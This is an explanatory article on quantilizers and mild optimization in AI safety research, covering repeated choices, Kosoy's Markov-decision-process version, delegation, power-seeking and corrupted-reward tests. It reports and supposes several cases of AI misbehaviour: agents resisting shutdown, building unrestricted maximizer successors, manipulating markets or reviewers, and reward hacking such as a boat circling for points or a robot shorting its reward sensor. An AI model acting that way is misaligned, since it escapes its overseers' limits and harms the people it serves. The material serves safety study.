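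Excluding the highest-scoring actions lowers expected utility without lowering the cap on hidden costs, so the guarantee against the adversary also falls. If the agent skips E and draws from the next tenth of the base distribution, it chooses D 9 per cent of the time and C 91 per cent, and expected utility drops from 6.22 to 5.27. An adversary with k = 0.1 can move the hidden cost to D and still subtract 1 unit, so the guarantee falls from 5.22 to 4.27.

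If the designers knew that the hidden cost was on E, the agent would still get 5.27, whereas the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer would get 5.22 if manipulation cost 100 and −3.78 if it cost 1,000. The exclusion can therefore help when designers have some reason to trust high scores less than others.

Gillen works out one such case. For each policy, or complete way of behaving, his agent has a probability distribution over the policy's true value instead of a single score. The distribution may be narrow for a familiar policy and wide for a strange one. The designers know that these beliefs are good on average for ordinary policies, in the sense that they have a limit on the average of −log φ, where φ is the probability density the agent assigns to the true value.

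The limit lets the adversary lower the value of strange policies more easily than familiar ones, because the agent is less sure about them. If the agent is confident that a policy is worth about 0.6, a true value of 0.2 has a very low probability density, and choosing it uses up much of the permitted error. If the agent's beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, choosing 0.2 uses up no more of the permitted error than choosing 0.6. In some of Gillen's simulations, the best response is to exclude the top-ranked policies because their estimates are too noisy. If the designers instead have a limit on the average distance between score and truth, as in Taylor's reading, the best response is always an ordinary quantilizer.

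In reply to Gillen's post, a reader observed that almost every method of restraining an agent is optimal under some assumption about the agent's errors. Showing that a rule is optimal is therefore weak support for it by itself, and designers should ask which assumption best describes the errors they expect. This applies to quantilizers too. Taylor's assumption is attractive because it requires no knowledge of where the errors are, but designers who have that knowledge do worse if they ignore it.

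An agent with enough knowledge would not need to choose at random. *AISC team report* (2023), by Gillen's team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, considers scores that consist of the true value plus random noise. In one example, the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, while the noise varies greatly from action to action, so a very high score mostly indicates a noisy estimate. The expected true value is highest for actions with modest scores and falls towards the average as scores rise further. An agent that knew the pattern of the noise could calculate which score has the highest expected true value and take an action with that score every time.

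The team also compared noise that rarely produces extreme errors with noise that produces them fairly often. Very high scores stopped indicating very high true values only when extreme errors were common enough, and more common than extreme true values. Otherwise, an agent that kept choosing higher scores also kept getting better results, so there would have been no reason to limit it.

The team concludes that an agent with correct beliefs about its errors should use them to correct its scores and then maximize expected utility. Such an agent would discount suspiciously high scores without a separate rule. But correct beliefs are hard to form, because the actions that look best are often unlike those for which the designers have data. If the beliefs are wrong, the corrected score is also a proxy, and maximizing it leads to the same Goodhart problem. In one of the team's simulations, some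 actions had reliable scores and others had almost meaningless ones. Even when the agent's estimates followed the same statistical pattern as the truth, the highest-ranked actions still included unsafe ones that turned out worse than expected. The team therefore considered soft optimizers, such as quantilizers, for agents whose beliefs about their own errors are imperfect.

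## What happens when the agent chooses many times

The guarantee in the previous section covers a single choice. Most agents choose repeatedly, and one that quantilizes separately at each step can move much further from its base distribution than a factor of 1/q. When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor had explained why in her original forum post, using an example with only two choices.

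### Saying two numbers

An agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility each time. Both numbers are uniformly random under the base distribution, and q is 0.125.

If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, it draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. Under the base distribution, such pairs occur only 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64 of the time. If these pairs have a hidden cost and no other pairs do, the agent's expected hidden cost is 64 times that of the base distribution.

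The agent could instead treat the pair as one action, rank all pairs by their sum and draw from the top eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. All the costly pairs are in this group and make up an eighth of it, so the agent picks a costly pair one time in eight. This is 8 times as often as under the base distribution, the factor that q = 0.125 should allow.

The second agent needs only a high total, so it may say 0.6 if its other number is at least 0.9. It averages 1.67 over the two games, compared with 1.875 for the first agent, but the first agent's total is higher because its cap is looser. An agent that ranked pairs and used q = 1/64 would have the same cap as the first agent, 64, and average 1.88. The optimality theorem implies that ranking pairs does at least as well for any given cap.

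### How the factor grows

When an agent makes n separate choices, the probability of a particular series of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. Each of these is at most 1/q times the base probability, so:

Q(a₁) × … × Q(aₙ) ≤ D(a₁) × … × D(aₙ) / qⁿ

The cap for the series is therefore (1/q)ⁿ. At q = 0.1, it reaches a million after six choices, so the agent could be certain to follow a series that human traders would follow one time in a million. An answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* warns that chaining together 100 actions at the 99th percentile is not the same as picking a policy at the 99th percentile. If an agent draws each of 100 actions from the top 1 per cent, the cap for the series is 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰.

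Designers could keep the total factor down by selecting less strictly at each step. For a total factor of 100 over 100 choices, q must be the hundredth root of 0.01, about 0.955. The agent then discards only the worst 4.5 per cent of the base distribution each time, which is close to imitation. In the trading example, this raises the expected utility of each choice from 1.95 to 2.00. For the same total factor over 1,000 choices, the agent would have to discard less than half a per cent at each step.

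Sampling human behaviour also reveals less about what such an agent will do as it makes more choices. If an agent makes 20 choices at q = 0.5, only about one in a million human records of 20 choices will consist entirely of actions the agent might have taken. Statisticians have a similar problem when they use records of one policy to estimate how well another would perform. They can weight each record by the product of its probability ratios, but the variance of these weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the curse of horizon. In one simulation it describes, the variance estimated from 100,000 runs was lower for 64 steps than for 32, which cannot be right. The runs that contributed most to the variance were too rare to appear in the sample. For the same reason, designers who look for hidden costs in records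 of human behaviour could miss the series of actions that incur them.

### Quantilizing whole plans

The original guarantee holds for any number of actions if the agent ranks complete plans and makes one random choice among them. A plan is a policy that specifies what the agent will do in each situation. The base distribution must then also be over complete plans.

This uses a given cap more efficiently than separate choices do. Suppose the agent in Taylor's example says 100 numbers instead of two:

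| Method | Average total | Cap for the series |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 50.0 | 1 |
| Separate choices, q = 0.955 | 52.3 | 100 |
| One choice among whole series, q = 0.01 | 57.7 | 100 |
| Separate choices, q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 10²⁰⁰ |

With a cap of 100, choosing among whole series gains more than three times as much over imitation as choosing each number separately. But it still falls far short of the 99.5 that the agent gets by selecting hard at every step. The cap allows only 6.6 bits of selection, which the agent has to spread over all 100 numbers. To get close to 99.5 by ranking whole series, it would need a tiny q and an impossible number of draws.

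The base distribution also becomes more dangerous as plans get longer. In the trading example, a human trader manipulates the market once in 1,000 choices. In a series of 100 choices, the chance of at least one manipulation is 9.5 per cent. Because manipulation scores so highly, practically every series in the top 1 per cent includes it. Even at q = 0.5, the agent would manipulate the market at some point in 19 per cent of series. The guarantee still holds, but it is relative to the risk of 100 human decisions, which is higher than the risk of one.

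Evaluating long plans is also difficult because the agent has to predict how the world will respond to every step. Designers also need a trustworthy distribution over complete plans, and they have less data for that than for single actions. Carey treated whole policies as the actions when he trained imitators on the top-ranked human demonstrations, each a complete game. The trained imitators still pick moves one at a time, so they only approximate a choice among whole policies.

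Designers might reduce the computation needed for the search by splitting a plan into parts that the agent can choose independently, but few real plans have fully independent parts. The agent could use an approximate split to propose promising plans, then reject some at random to restore the correct probabilities. This works only if the agent can calculate how likely each complete plan is under both the approximate split and the correct distribution.

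Some tasks also require unusual plans. According to the forum answer, an agent meant to cure cancer has to do something people don't normally do, so designers can't also restrict it to likely behaviour. Its author thought that moderation at each step might still help somewhat, but could not say what kind of guarantee would replace the original one.

### Assuming that costs add up

Taylor's other option is to make a stronger assumption: the hidden cost of a series is the sum of a separate cost for each choice, and the choices don't affect one another. The single-choice guarantee limits each expected cost to 1/q times its base value, so the expected total is also at most 1/q times its base value, regardless of the number of choices. In the table above, the agent that selects at q = 0.01 for every number would have a cost factor of at most 100 instead of 10²⁰⁰.

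Quantilizing each decision separately may be reasonable when each action does its own damage. Over 100 trading decisions, human traders would manipulate the market 0.1 times on average, and a 0.1-quantilizer would do so once on average. If every manipulation does the same damage, the quantilizer's expected damage is 10 times that of the human traders, as the guarantee allows.

But suppose the market can absorb two manipulations and crashes at the third. Human traders then have about a 0.015 per cent chance of causing a crash within the 100 decisions, while the quantilizer has a 7.9 per cent chance, more than 500 times as high. In general, if a harm requires m particular choices, quantilizing each decision separately can make the harm up to (1/q)ᵐ times as likely.

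In an extreme example from Taylor, a trading AI decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer happens to record the decisions in a file, writing 0 for a purchase and 1 for a sale. After a million decisions, that computer runs the file as a program. If the AI buys and sells in the right order, the file will contain the source code of a hostile AI.

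Each of these million decisions is ordinary, but random trading would produce that exact series with a probability of only one in 2 to the power of 1,000,000. An agent that makes a particular decision with certainty only doubles that decision's base probability, so designers who assume that costs add up would still conclude that the agent does at most twice the expected damage of random trading.

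Taylor notes that separate quantilizing would not produce the hostile program, because the agent would rank each trade by that trade's own expected utility. She offers the example as an objection to the assumption, which would let designers approve the dangerous agent. Her intuition is that separate quantilizing is usually safe, and she asks whether some intermediate assumption would permit it while ruling out the agent that writes the program. One such assumption would limit how many choices a harm can depend on, but designers would need some reason to believe it.

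### Kosoy's version for Markov decision processes

Taylor's argument about additive costs also requires that one choice doesn't affect the situation in which the agent makes the next. In 2018, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy removed this restriction by extending quantilization to finite Markov decision processes. (Tom Everitt and colleagues had analysed a different version for reinforcement learning in 2017.) A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action.

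Kosoy replaces the base distribution with a reference policy σ, for example the way a human would act in each state. The hidden cost becomes a hidden, non-negative penalty for each state. Designers know only that the average penalty under σ is at most k. This is a weighted average over time in which later moments usually count for less. An imaginary adversary then chooses the penalties, as in Taylor's second interpretation of the rule. Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it has the best guaranteed value against this adversary.

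Let d_π(s) be the weighted share of time that a policy π spends in state s. The adversary will put the whole penalty on the state whose share π has raised by the largest factor compared with σ, so the guaranteed value of π is:

Σ d_π(s) × R(s) − k × max [d_π(s) / d_σ(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for state s, and the maximum is over all states that π visits. If π visits a state that σ never visits, the adversary can make the loss unlimited.

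Kosoy's formula depends on how much time the agent spends in each state, so it accounts for small deviations that lead to unusual states. Suppose an agent can reach a state only by starting with three particular moves, each of which a human makes one time in ten. If those moves have the highest scores, an agent that quantilizes each move at q = 0.1 will always make them, and so reach the state 1,000 times as often as a human would. The penalty would then be at least 1,000k, even though no single move became more than 10 times as likely.

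If an agent could choose any distribution over states, the best one would be an ordinary quantilizer's, taken from the top fraction of the states that σ visits. But an agent usually has to pass through some states to get to others. The solution is therefore no longer a simple top fraction, though it shares several properties with the ordinary optimal policy for a Markov decision process:

- Some quantilal policy depends only on the current state and the time, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.
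- If the weight of each moment falls by a constant factor λ per step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state.
- If σ also depends only on the current state, the guaranteed value converges as λ approaches 1, which means that it settles down as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future.

Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to choose actions at random. If the agent always headed for the best state, it might increase the share of time it spends there by too large a factor.

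Kosoy also showed that a computer can find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Her first algorithm calculated the guaranteed value exactly and the policy to any desired accuracy, and a later one calculated the policy exactly. The later algorithm solves a linear program, a standard type of problem in which the quantity to maximize and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time that the agent spends taking each action in each state. The constraints are that:

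- the shares are not negative and add up to 1
- the time spent in each state matches the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from other states
- the agent spends no time in states that σ never visits
- for every other state s, the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus k × d_π(s) / d_σ(s)

After the program finds the shares, the agent chooses each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the time spent in that state. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,001 unknowns, whereas a list of every series of 100 actions would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

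The same change solves the statisticians' problem. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) replaces the product of probability ratios over a whole record with a ratio of how often the two policies visit each state. Two policies can differ at every step and still have the same visit frequencies, as when one robot walks clockwise around a ring of rooms and another walks anticlockwise. A limit on visits to rooms would treat both robots the same, so it is safe only if the direction of travel does no harm.

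Kosoy's penalties also add up over time. They can depend only on what the state includes, so they can cover Taylor's hostile program only if designers include the other computer's file in the state. The model then has more than 2 to the power of 1,000,000 states. The algorithm is fast only relative to the number of states, so it would be useless here. It also requires designers to know in advance how every action changes the state. Kosoy left unknown environments, continuous states and states that the agent can only partly observe to future work.

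### Agents that take thousands of steps

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested a related idea on agents that learn by trial and error in *Correlated Proxies*. They compared penalizing an agent for choosing different actions from a base policy with penalizing it for visiting different states. One of their agents gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. An agent could stay close to the base policy's doses by giving slightly less insulin each time, yet the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

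In this test, the base policy had a true score of −72.6 thousand, where scores closer to zero are better. An agent trained with no penalty scored −599 thousand. The better of two penalties on actions gave −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy. The best penalty on states and actions together gave −47.6 thousand, and training directly on the true objective gave −43.4 thousand. The difference between the two kinds of penalty was much smaller in a traffic simulation, where penalties on actions achieved most of the possible improvement.

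Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward in general. For visits, they derived a guarantee that depends on the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

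Here χ² is the ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the base policy's, averaged over the agent's own visits, minus 1. Kosoy's formula uses the largest ratio instead of the average. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation when χ² = 1. When χ² = 4, the lower limit on the improvement is −0.25 standard deviations, so the agent may do worse than the base policy.

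Limits on visits can also prevent useful changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) argues that keeping an agent near a safe reference policy creates a conflict between preventing harmful shortcuts and allowing real improvement. The paper's agent has no reference policy. When it encounters a new experience, it predicts how it would behave with and without learning from it, and rejects the experience if the change would be for the worse by its current estimate of value. It needs a set of harmless experiences to begin with, so it also relies on trusted data.

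For a chatbot that gives a single answer, limiting actions is the same as limiting visits if the whole answer, rather than each piece the model writes, counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two limits to differ once developers trained language models to hold long conversations and use tools. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark on which agents average more than 400 tool calls per task. If an agent quantilized each of 400 calls separately at q = 0.9, which discards only the worst tenth, the cap for the series would be about 2 × 10¹⁸. To keep the cap at 100, the agent could discard only about the worst 1.1 per cent each time.

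Designers of such an agent could combine the two approaches by quantilizing each task as a whole and assuming that costs add up across tasks, but not necessarily within them. At q = 0.1, an agent that completed 50 unrelated tasks would have at most 10 times the base distribution's expected hidden cost. If a harm could depend on all 50 tasks together, the limit would be 10⁵⁰ times that cost.

This compromise is harder to justify when tasks affect one another. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely, wake up when an event arrives, and save information for later runs. What an agent saves in one run can change what it does in another, much as the file in Taylor's example connects a million separate trades. Designers would have to include the agent's memory in the state or quantilize over a period long enough to cover the effects of what it saves.

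## What the rule does about effort, impact and delegation

Bostrom's idea of domesticity, limiting an AI's ambitions and activities, can mean at least three things: giving the AI a modest goal, keeping its side effects small, or limiting the effort it puts into searching for a plan. Quantilizing makes the limit on effort precise, since q fixes how many bits of selection the agent applies. It reduces side effects only if actions with large effects are rare in the base distribution, and it doesn't make the goal modest.

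Yudkowsky's Arbital article on mild optimization also treats these as separate properties and argues that an AI needs all of them. An AI that only optimizes mildly might find an easy plan that happens to turn whole galaxies into pink cars. In his view, an AI with a small, achievable goal, a penalty on impact and a limit on effort is much more likely to paint one car pink and stop.

A quantilizer can have large side effects because the rule accounts for how unusual an action is, but not for how much the action changes the world. Suppose the base distribution consists of a central banker's decisions, and the banker drastically changes interest rates at one meeting in 20. If drastic changes score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will make one at half of its meetings.

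The rule works with any utility function, so designers can make the goal as ambitious as they like. Even a limited goal can conflict with human interests. An agent whose goal is to make only a few trillion paper clips may expect people to shut it down, which gives it a reason to stop them. Quantilizing makes the agent less likely to resist shutdown only if such resistance is rare in the base distribution.

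Researchers have developed separate methods for side effects. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposes attainable utility preservation, which rewards an agent for its task but penalizes it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. For example, a factory robot that breaks equipment can no longer do many jobs that need it, so the robot is penalized even if nobody thought to forbid the damage. Turner found that this produced cautious but effective behaviour even when he generated the other tasks at random.

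An agent that maximizes its reward minus such a penalty will still exploit any flaw in the penalty. Yudkowsky argues that mild optimization would put less pressure on the flaw. Suppose the designers of the trading agent penalize market manipulation enough to rank plan E last, but overlook a variant of the plan that human traders choose one time in 10,000. If the variant now scores highest, a maximizer will always choose it, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer will choose it one time in 1,000. Designers could also build the penalty into the base distribution by giving high-impact actions a lower probability.

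### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper suggests that a quantilizer could have a large effect where its designers want one and a small effect elsewhere. MIRI calls this "targeted-impact" quantilization. The designers require low impact only in a domain they specify. This might provide much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in harm.

Suppose an agent designs bridges and sends each design to a reviewer with a covering note. The agent's designers want much better bridges, but they don't want the agent to influence the reviewer's judgement. Under the base distribution, one note in a million is manipulative. If the agent ranks its submissions by the reviewer's rating, the manipulative ones may rank highest, and at q = 0.001 the agent could send as many as one in every 1,000 submissions with a manipulative note.

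The agent could instead rank the designs by their performance in an engineering simulation and sample from the top thousandth of the base distribution. If manipulative notes are equally common with good and bad designs, the frequency of manipulation stays at one in a million, however small q is.

The selection rule and its worst-case guarantee have not changed, and at least one reader of Taylor's paper could not see where the improvement came from. In the bridge example, the improvement comes from scoring only the design and from using a base distribution in which design and manipulation are unrelated. If the people who write manipulative notes also tend to design the best bridges, the frequency of manipulation can again rise by a factor of up to 1/q. A bridge that does well in the simulation may also have a fault that the simulation misses.

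### Delegating to a maximizer

A satisficer may build a maximizer because doing so meets its threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this problem, because maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. The probability-ratio cap applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other action. If one human plan in a million involves building a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer will do so at most once in 100,000 decisions, however much expected utility it would gain.

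This protection depends on people rarely delegating in this way. Yudkowsky observes that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence would eventually get lazy and build an AI to do the work, because that takes only limited effort. If one plan in 50 involves handing the job to a powerful optimizer, and those plans score highest, a 0.1-quantilizer will choose one of them a fifth of the time.

*Embedded Agency* also warns that quantilizing probably doesn't "tile". An agent design tiles if the agent preserves the design when it improves itself or builds new agents. A quantilizer has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer. Suppose 1 per cent of the plans in the base distribution build a successor. Half of these build a maximizer and score highest, and the other half build a quantilizer and score next highest. The agent then builds each kind 5 per cent of the time at q = 0.1, but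 always builds a maximizer at q = 0.005.

A successor that is also a quantilizer can weaken the original limit. If it uses the first agent's choices as its base distribution and applies the same q, it can be up to 1/q² times as likely as a human to take a given action, instead of 1/q times.

Yudkowsky nevertheless considers the effect on delegation the most important idea in quantilizing. His view is compatible with the objection in *Embedded Agency*. A quantilizer seldom builds a maximizer if its base distribution seldom does, but when it does build a successor, its ranking still favours the one with the highest expected utility.

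Yudkowsky considers preventing this kind of escape the central problem in mild optimization. He wants the optimization done by anything the agent builds to count against the agent's own limit, so that a mild agent may build an equally mild one but not a maximizer. He wants the same to apply to optimizing processes that arise by accident inside the agent or its surroundings. Taylor's rule limits how often the agent builds a successor, but not how hard the successor optimizes.

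### Comparing with doing nothing

Yudkowsky calls quantilizing a "weird idea" that may be incremental progress towards mild optimization that remains stable when an agent modifies itself. Taylor's base distribution is over actions, whereas the agent Yudkowsky describes on Arbital estimates outcomes relative to a null action (what would happen if it did nothing) and aims for a random outcome in, say, the top 1 per cent.

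Suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of recovering without treatment. With q = 0.2, Yudkowsky's agent could make recovery certain, because recoveries are the top fifth of the outcomes. With q = 0.5, it could raise the chance to 40 per cent. Taylor's agent would pick from the treatments that doctors use, and the patient's chances would depend on how good those treatments are. If doing nothing were the only action in its base distribution, it would do nothing at every value of q.

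An agent that compares outcomes may use a method no doctor would consider, provided the result is likely enough to occur anyway. Whether this is safe depends on how much detail outcomes include. If they include only whether the patient recovers, the agent may use a treatment with terrible side effects. If they also include the treatment, every treatment has zero probability under the null action, so the agent can't treat the patient at all.

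The null action also leads to one of Yudkowsky's reservations. If a good long-term future would normally be very unlikely, the agent would try to fall short of it. He expects a similar problem with impact penalties that count a good future as a large impact. A base distribution over human actions helps if people would sometimes bring about the good outcome, but the cap still limits how often the agent does so. If one research plan in a million would cure a disease, a 0.001-quantilizer will choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 decisions.

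### A maximizer with a short message

A forum post dated 16 November 2021 in LessWrong's index argues that a quantilizer is effectively a maximizer whose output is limited to log2(1/q) bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs and were generally not satisfied with that approach, so the post concludes that quantilizers are a failure too.

The argument assumes that the base distribution gives more probability to plans with shorter descriptions, which may not be true of human behaviour. In the trading example, three bits are enough to number all five plans, so a maximizer with a three-bit message would always choose plan E, market manipulation. A quantilizer with three bits of selection (q = 1/8) would choose E only 0.8 per cent of the time.

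A limit on output length would give similar protection if common plans had short codes and rare plans had long ones. Suppose the code for a plan with base probability D(a) is log2(1/D(a)) bits long, rounded up. Plan A takes one bit, C takes four and E takes ten. Any plan that fits into n bits has a base probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ, so a maximizer restricted to n bits stays within a cap of 2ⁿ even though it always picks the same plan. With four bits it would pick C, for an expected utility of 5, while a quantilizer with the same cap (q = 1/16) averages 6.95.

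In this version, the safety comes from the code, which contains much the same information about human traders as the base distribution. An ordinary text channel has no such code, so a few words can describe a plan that no human trader would try. The weakness of ordinary output limits is therefore not good evidence against a quantilizer that samples from human behaviour.

The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of extra bits, which the post describes as reasonably sized. The constant matters little when q is extremely small, but at q = 0.01 the agent has only 6.6 bits of selection. If the constant were 100 bits, the comparison would be with a maximizer that can choose among more than 10³² messages. The criticism is more serious for a quantilizer with a very small q and a base distribution over short computer programs.

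### Do quantilizers seek power?

Many researchers expect capable agents to seek power because resources and open options help with almost any goal. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely to seize control of resources if such plans were bizarre under its base distribution. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a result that seems to conflict with this suggestion.

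The introductory example uses the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer turns right under the four that give one of the fruits the highest utility.

At q = 0.5, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the three outcomes takes the best outcome two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time. It is therefore also more likely to survive than to die under the same four assignments.

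The general theorem covers any finite set of options with a uniform base distribution, and any value of q. It applies when one group of options contains n copies of another, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the smaller group into each copy while leaving the full set of options unchanged. In the game, the two fruits are two copies of death. For any utility function, at least n times as many rearrangements of its values among the outcomes make the quantilizer favour the larger group as make it favour the smaller one. Since an agent with more power usually has more options, the larger group will often be the one that preserves power.

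Much of this comes from the uniform base distribution. At q = 1 the quantilizer ignores its utility function, yet it survives two thirds of the time because two of the three outcomes involve survival. A uniform distribution over outcomes is also very different from random behaviour. As the paper points out, turning a steering wheel at random is not the same as driving to a randomly chosen destination.

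Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the same result holds for other base distributions that make each option in the larger group at least as likely as every option in the smaller group. The conjecture doesn't cover the case Taylor cares about, in which the base distribution makes power-seeking rare.

The tendency can disappear in that case. Suppose the base distribution gives death, which stands for an AI accepting shutdown, a probability of 98 per cent and each fruit 1 per cent. At q = 0.5, the agent avoids shutdown at most 4 per cent of the time, whichever of the six assignments it has. But at q = 0.01 it always takes the best outcome, so four of the six assignments again lead it to avoid shutdown, even though the base distribution strongly favours shutdown.

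The theorem also counts possible utility functions, so it doesn't give the probability that an agent with one particular utility function will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI. They make exceptions for agents whose goals match human interests and for agents whose behaviour doesn't change in the required way when someone changes their goals. The agent in the shutdown example is in the second group at q = 0.5 but not at q = 0.01.

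### Aiming for a target value

Some researchers have tried to limit the goal instead of the search. Jobst Heitzig announced one such project, SatisfIA, in November 2023, and a series of posts on its designs began in April 2024. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a summary of the project, describes agents whose goals are constraints, or "aspirations", that they try to fulfil without maximizing anything. One aspiration might be for expected utility to equal a target value. The summary calls the approach roughly related to quantilizing but largely complementary to it.

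The trading example shows the difference. A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected utility of 6.22 because of the plans in the top tenth. An agent that targets 6.22 could reach the same average by choosing C 59 per cent of the time and D 41 per cent, and never manipulate the market. But it could also choose A 95 per cent of the time and E 5 per cent, and manipulate the market five times as often as the quantilizer.

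A target therefore removes the incentive to score higher but doesn't specify how the agent should reach it, so designers need another rule for choosing among the ways to do so. The first mixture also makes D about 45 times as likely as it is among human traders, well above the quantilizer's cap of 10. That would matter if D caused some hidden harm. Designers could combine the two methods by requiring the agent to meet the target while staying within the cap.

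### Was Taylor the first?

The idea of limiting an AI's optimization predates 2015. Simon had described satisficing in the 1950s, and Bostrom's book had discussed domesticity. The forum post *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* describes both satisficers and low-impact AIs as attempts to place an absolute limit on optimization. A quantilizer's limit is instead relative to its base distribution.

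Economists already had a rule with a similar name. In *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, Rostek (2010) models a person who judges each action by a chosen quantile of its possible outcomes. Someone who uses the median would prefer a 60 per cent chance of $10 to a certain $9, because the gamble's median outcome is $10. Using the lowest quantile means comparing worst cases, and using the highest means comparing best cases. Rostek's quantile describes the possible results of a single action, whereas Taylor's describes an action's rank among other actions. Rostek's rule also selects the action with the best quantile, so it doesn't limit how far the choice may depart from ordinary behaviour.

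The cross-entropy method, an established search technique, is closer to Taylor's rule. It samples solutions from a distribution, keeps a percentage with the highest scores, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. A single round resembles quantilizing, but the method is meant to find very good solutions, so the selection compounds over repeated rounds. Six rounds that each keep the top tenth amount to selecting roughly the top millionth of the original distribution.

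The cross-entropy method can also rank solutions differently from a quantilizer. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (2013) shows that when evaluations are noisy, keeping the top percentage optimizes a quantile of the scores instead of their expected value. Suppose one plan always earns 5, while another earns 20 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The first plan has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 2. But if the method tries each plan 500 times and keeps the best 5 per cent of results, all 50 will probably be runs in which the second plan earned 20. A quantilizer would rank the first plan higher because it ranks plans by expected utility.

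Some of the safety argument also predates the rule. Taylor's forum post of September 2015 reframes ideas from two earlier posts, "Learning a concept using only positive examples" and "The AI, the best human advisor". The first post had already explained that if no action becomes much more likely than it is under a trusted distribution, the expected cost can't rise by much.

Taylor appears to have been the first to treat a single random draw from the top of a trusted distribution as a complete decision rule for an AI, and to prove that this rule gives the highest expected utility possible under a given limit on hidden costs. Others had already selected a top fraction or proposed that an AI should stop short of maximizing.

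## Tests in small environments, 2017 to 2019

Two years after Taylor's proposal, researchers began to test quantilizers in simple simulations. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward that is false in some situations. In one of their examples, a boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by circling a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, making it show the maximum reward.

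### False rewards

The model is a Markov decision process in which each state has two rewards between 0 and 1: an observed reward, which the agent sees, and a true reward, which its designers care about. The two are equal except in "corrupt" states, where they may differ by any amount. A corrupt state gives the same false reward on every visit, so the agent can't average the error away as it could with random noise. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets per step than one that knows the true rewards. Regret ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

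If any state may be corrupt, no agent can do well. For every environment, there is then another with the same observed rewards, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. An agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its gains in one are offset by losses in the other. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it can't rule out that the reward for baking is the false one.

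Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m states are corrupt. (They call this number q, but it is unrelated to the fraction q that a quantilizer keeps.) They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and where good states are common. At least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

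A reward maximizer can fail almost completely even then. It settles in the state with the highest observed reward, which may be a corrupt state with almost no true reward. With 1,000 states, at least two of which may be corrupt, its worst-case regret is 0.999.

An agent that tries to maximize the true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence, can do just as badly. If it cannot learn which states are corrupt, it usually comes to favour a particular observed reward, and the state where it observes that reward may be corrupt. The team at AI Safety Camp later recommended that an agent with correct beliefs about its errors correct its scores and maximize the result, but this agent has no data from which to form such beliefs.

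### A random choice among good states

The quantilizing agent in the paper wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from the states whose observed reward is at least δ, goes to that state and stays there. Unlike in Taylor's rule, the base distribution gives every state the same probability and does not involve human behaviour, and the cut-off is a fixed reward instead of a fixed share of probability. The cut-off is like a satisficer's threshold, but this agent is equally likely to pick any state that meets it.

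If there are |S| states, at least (1 − δ)|S| of them have a reward of δ or more. At most m of these are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least:

δ × (1 − m / ((1 − δ)|S|))

Raising δ makes each good state worth more, but it also leaves fewer good states, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(m/|S|), which gives:

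regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))²

If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97 and regret is at most about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for the maximizer. The agent keeps at least 3.2 per cent of the states, so its chance of landing in a corrupt one is at most 3.2 per cent. The limit on regret rises to 0.19 with 1 per cent corrupt and to 0.53 with 10 per cent.

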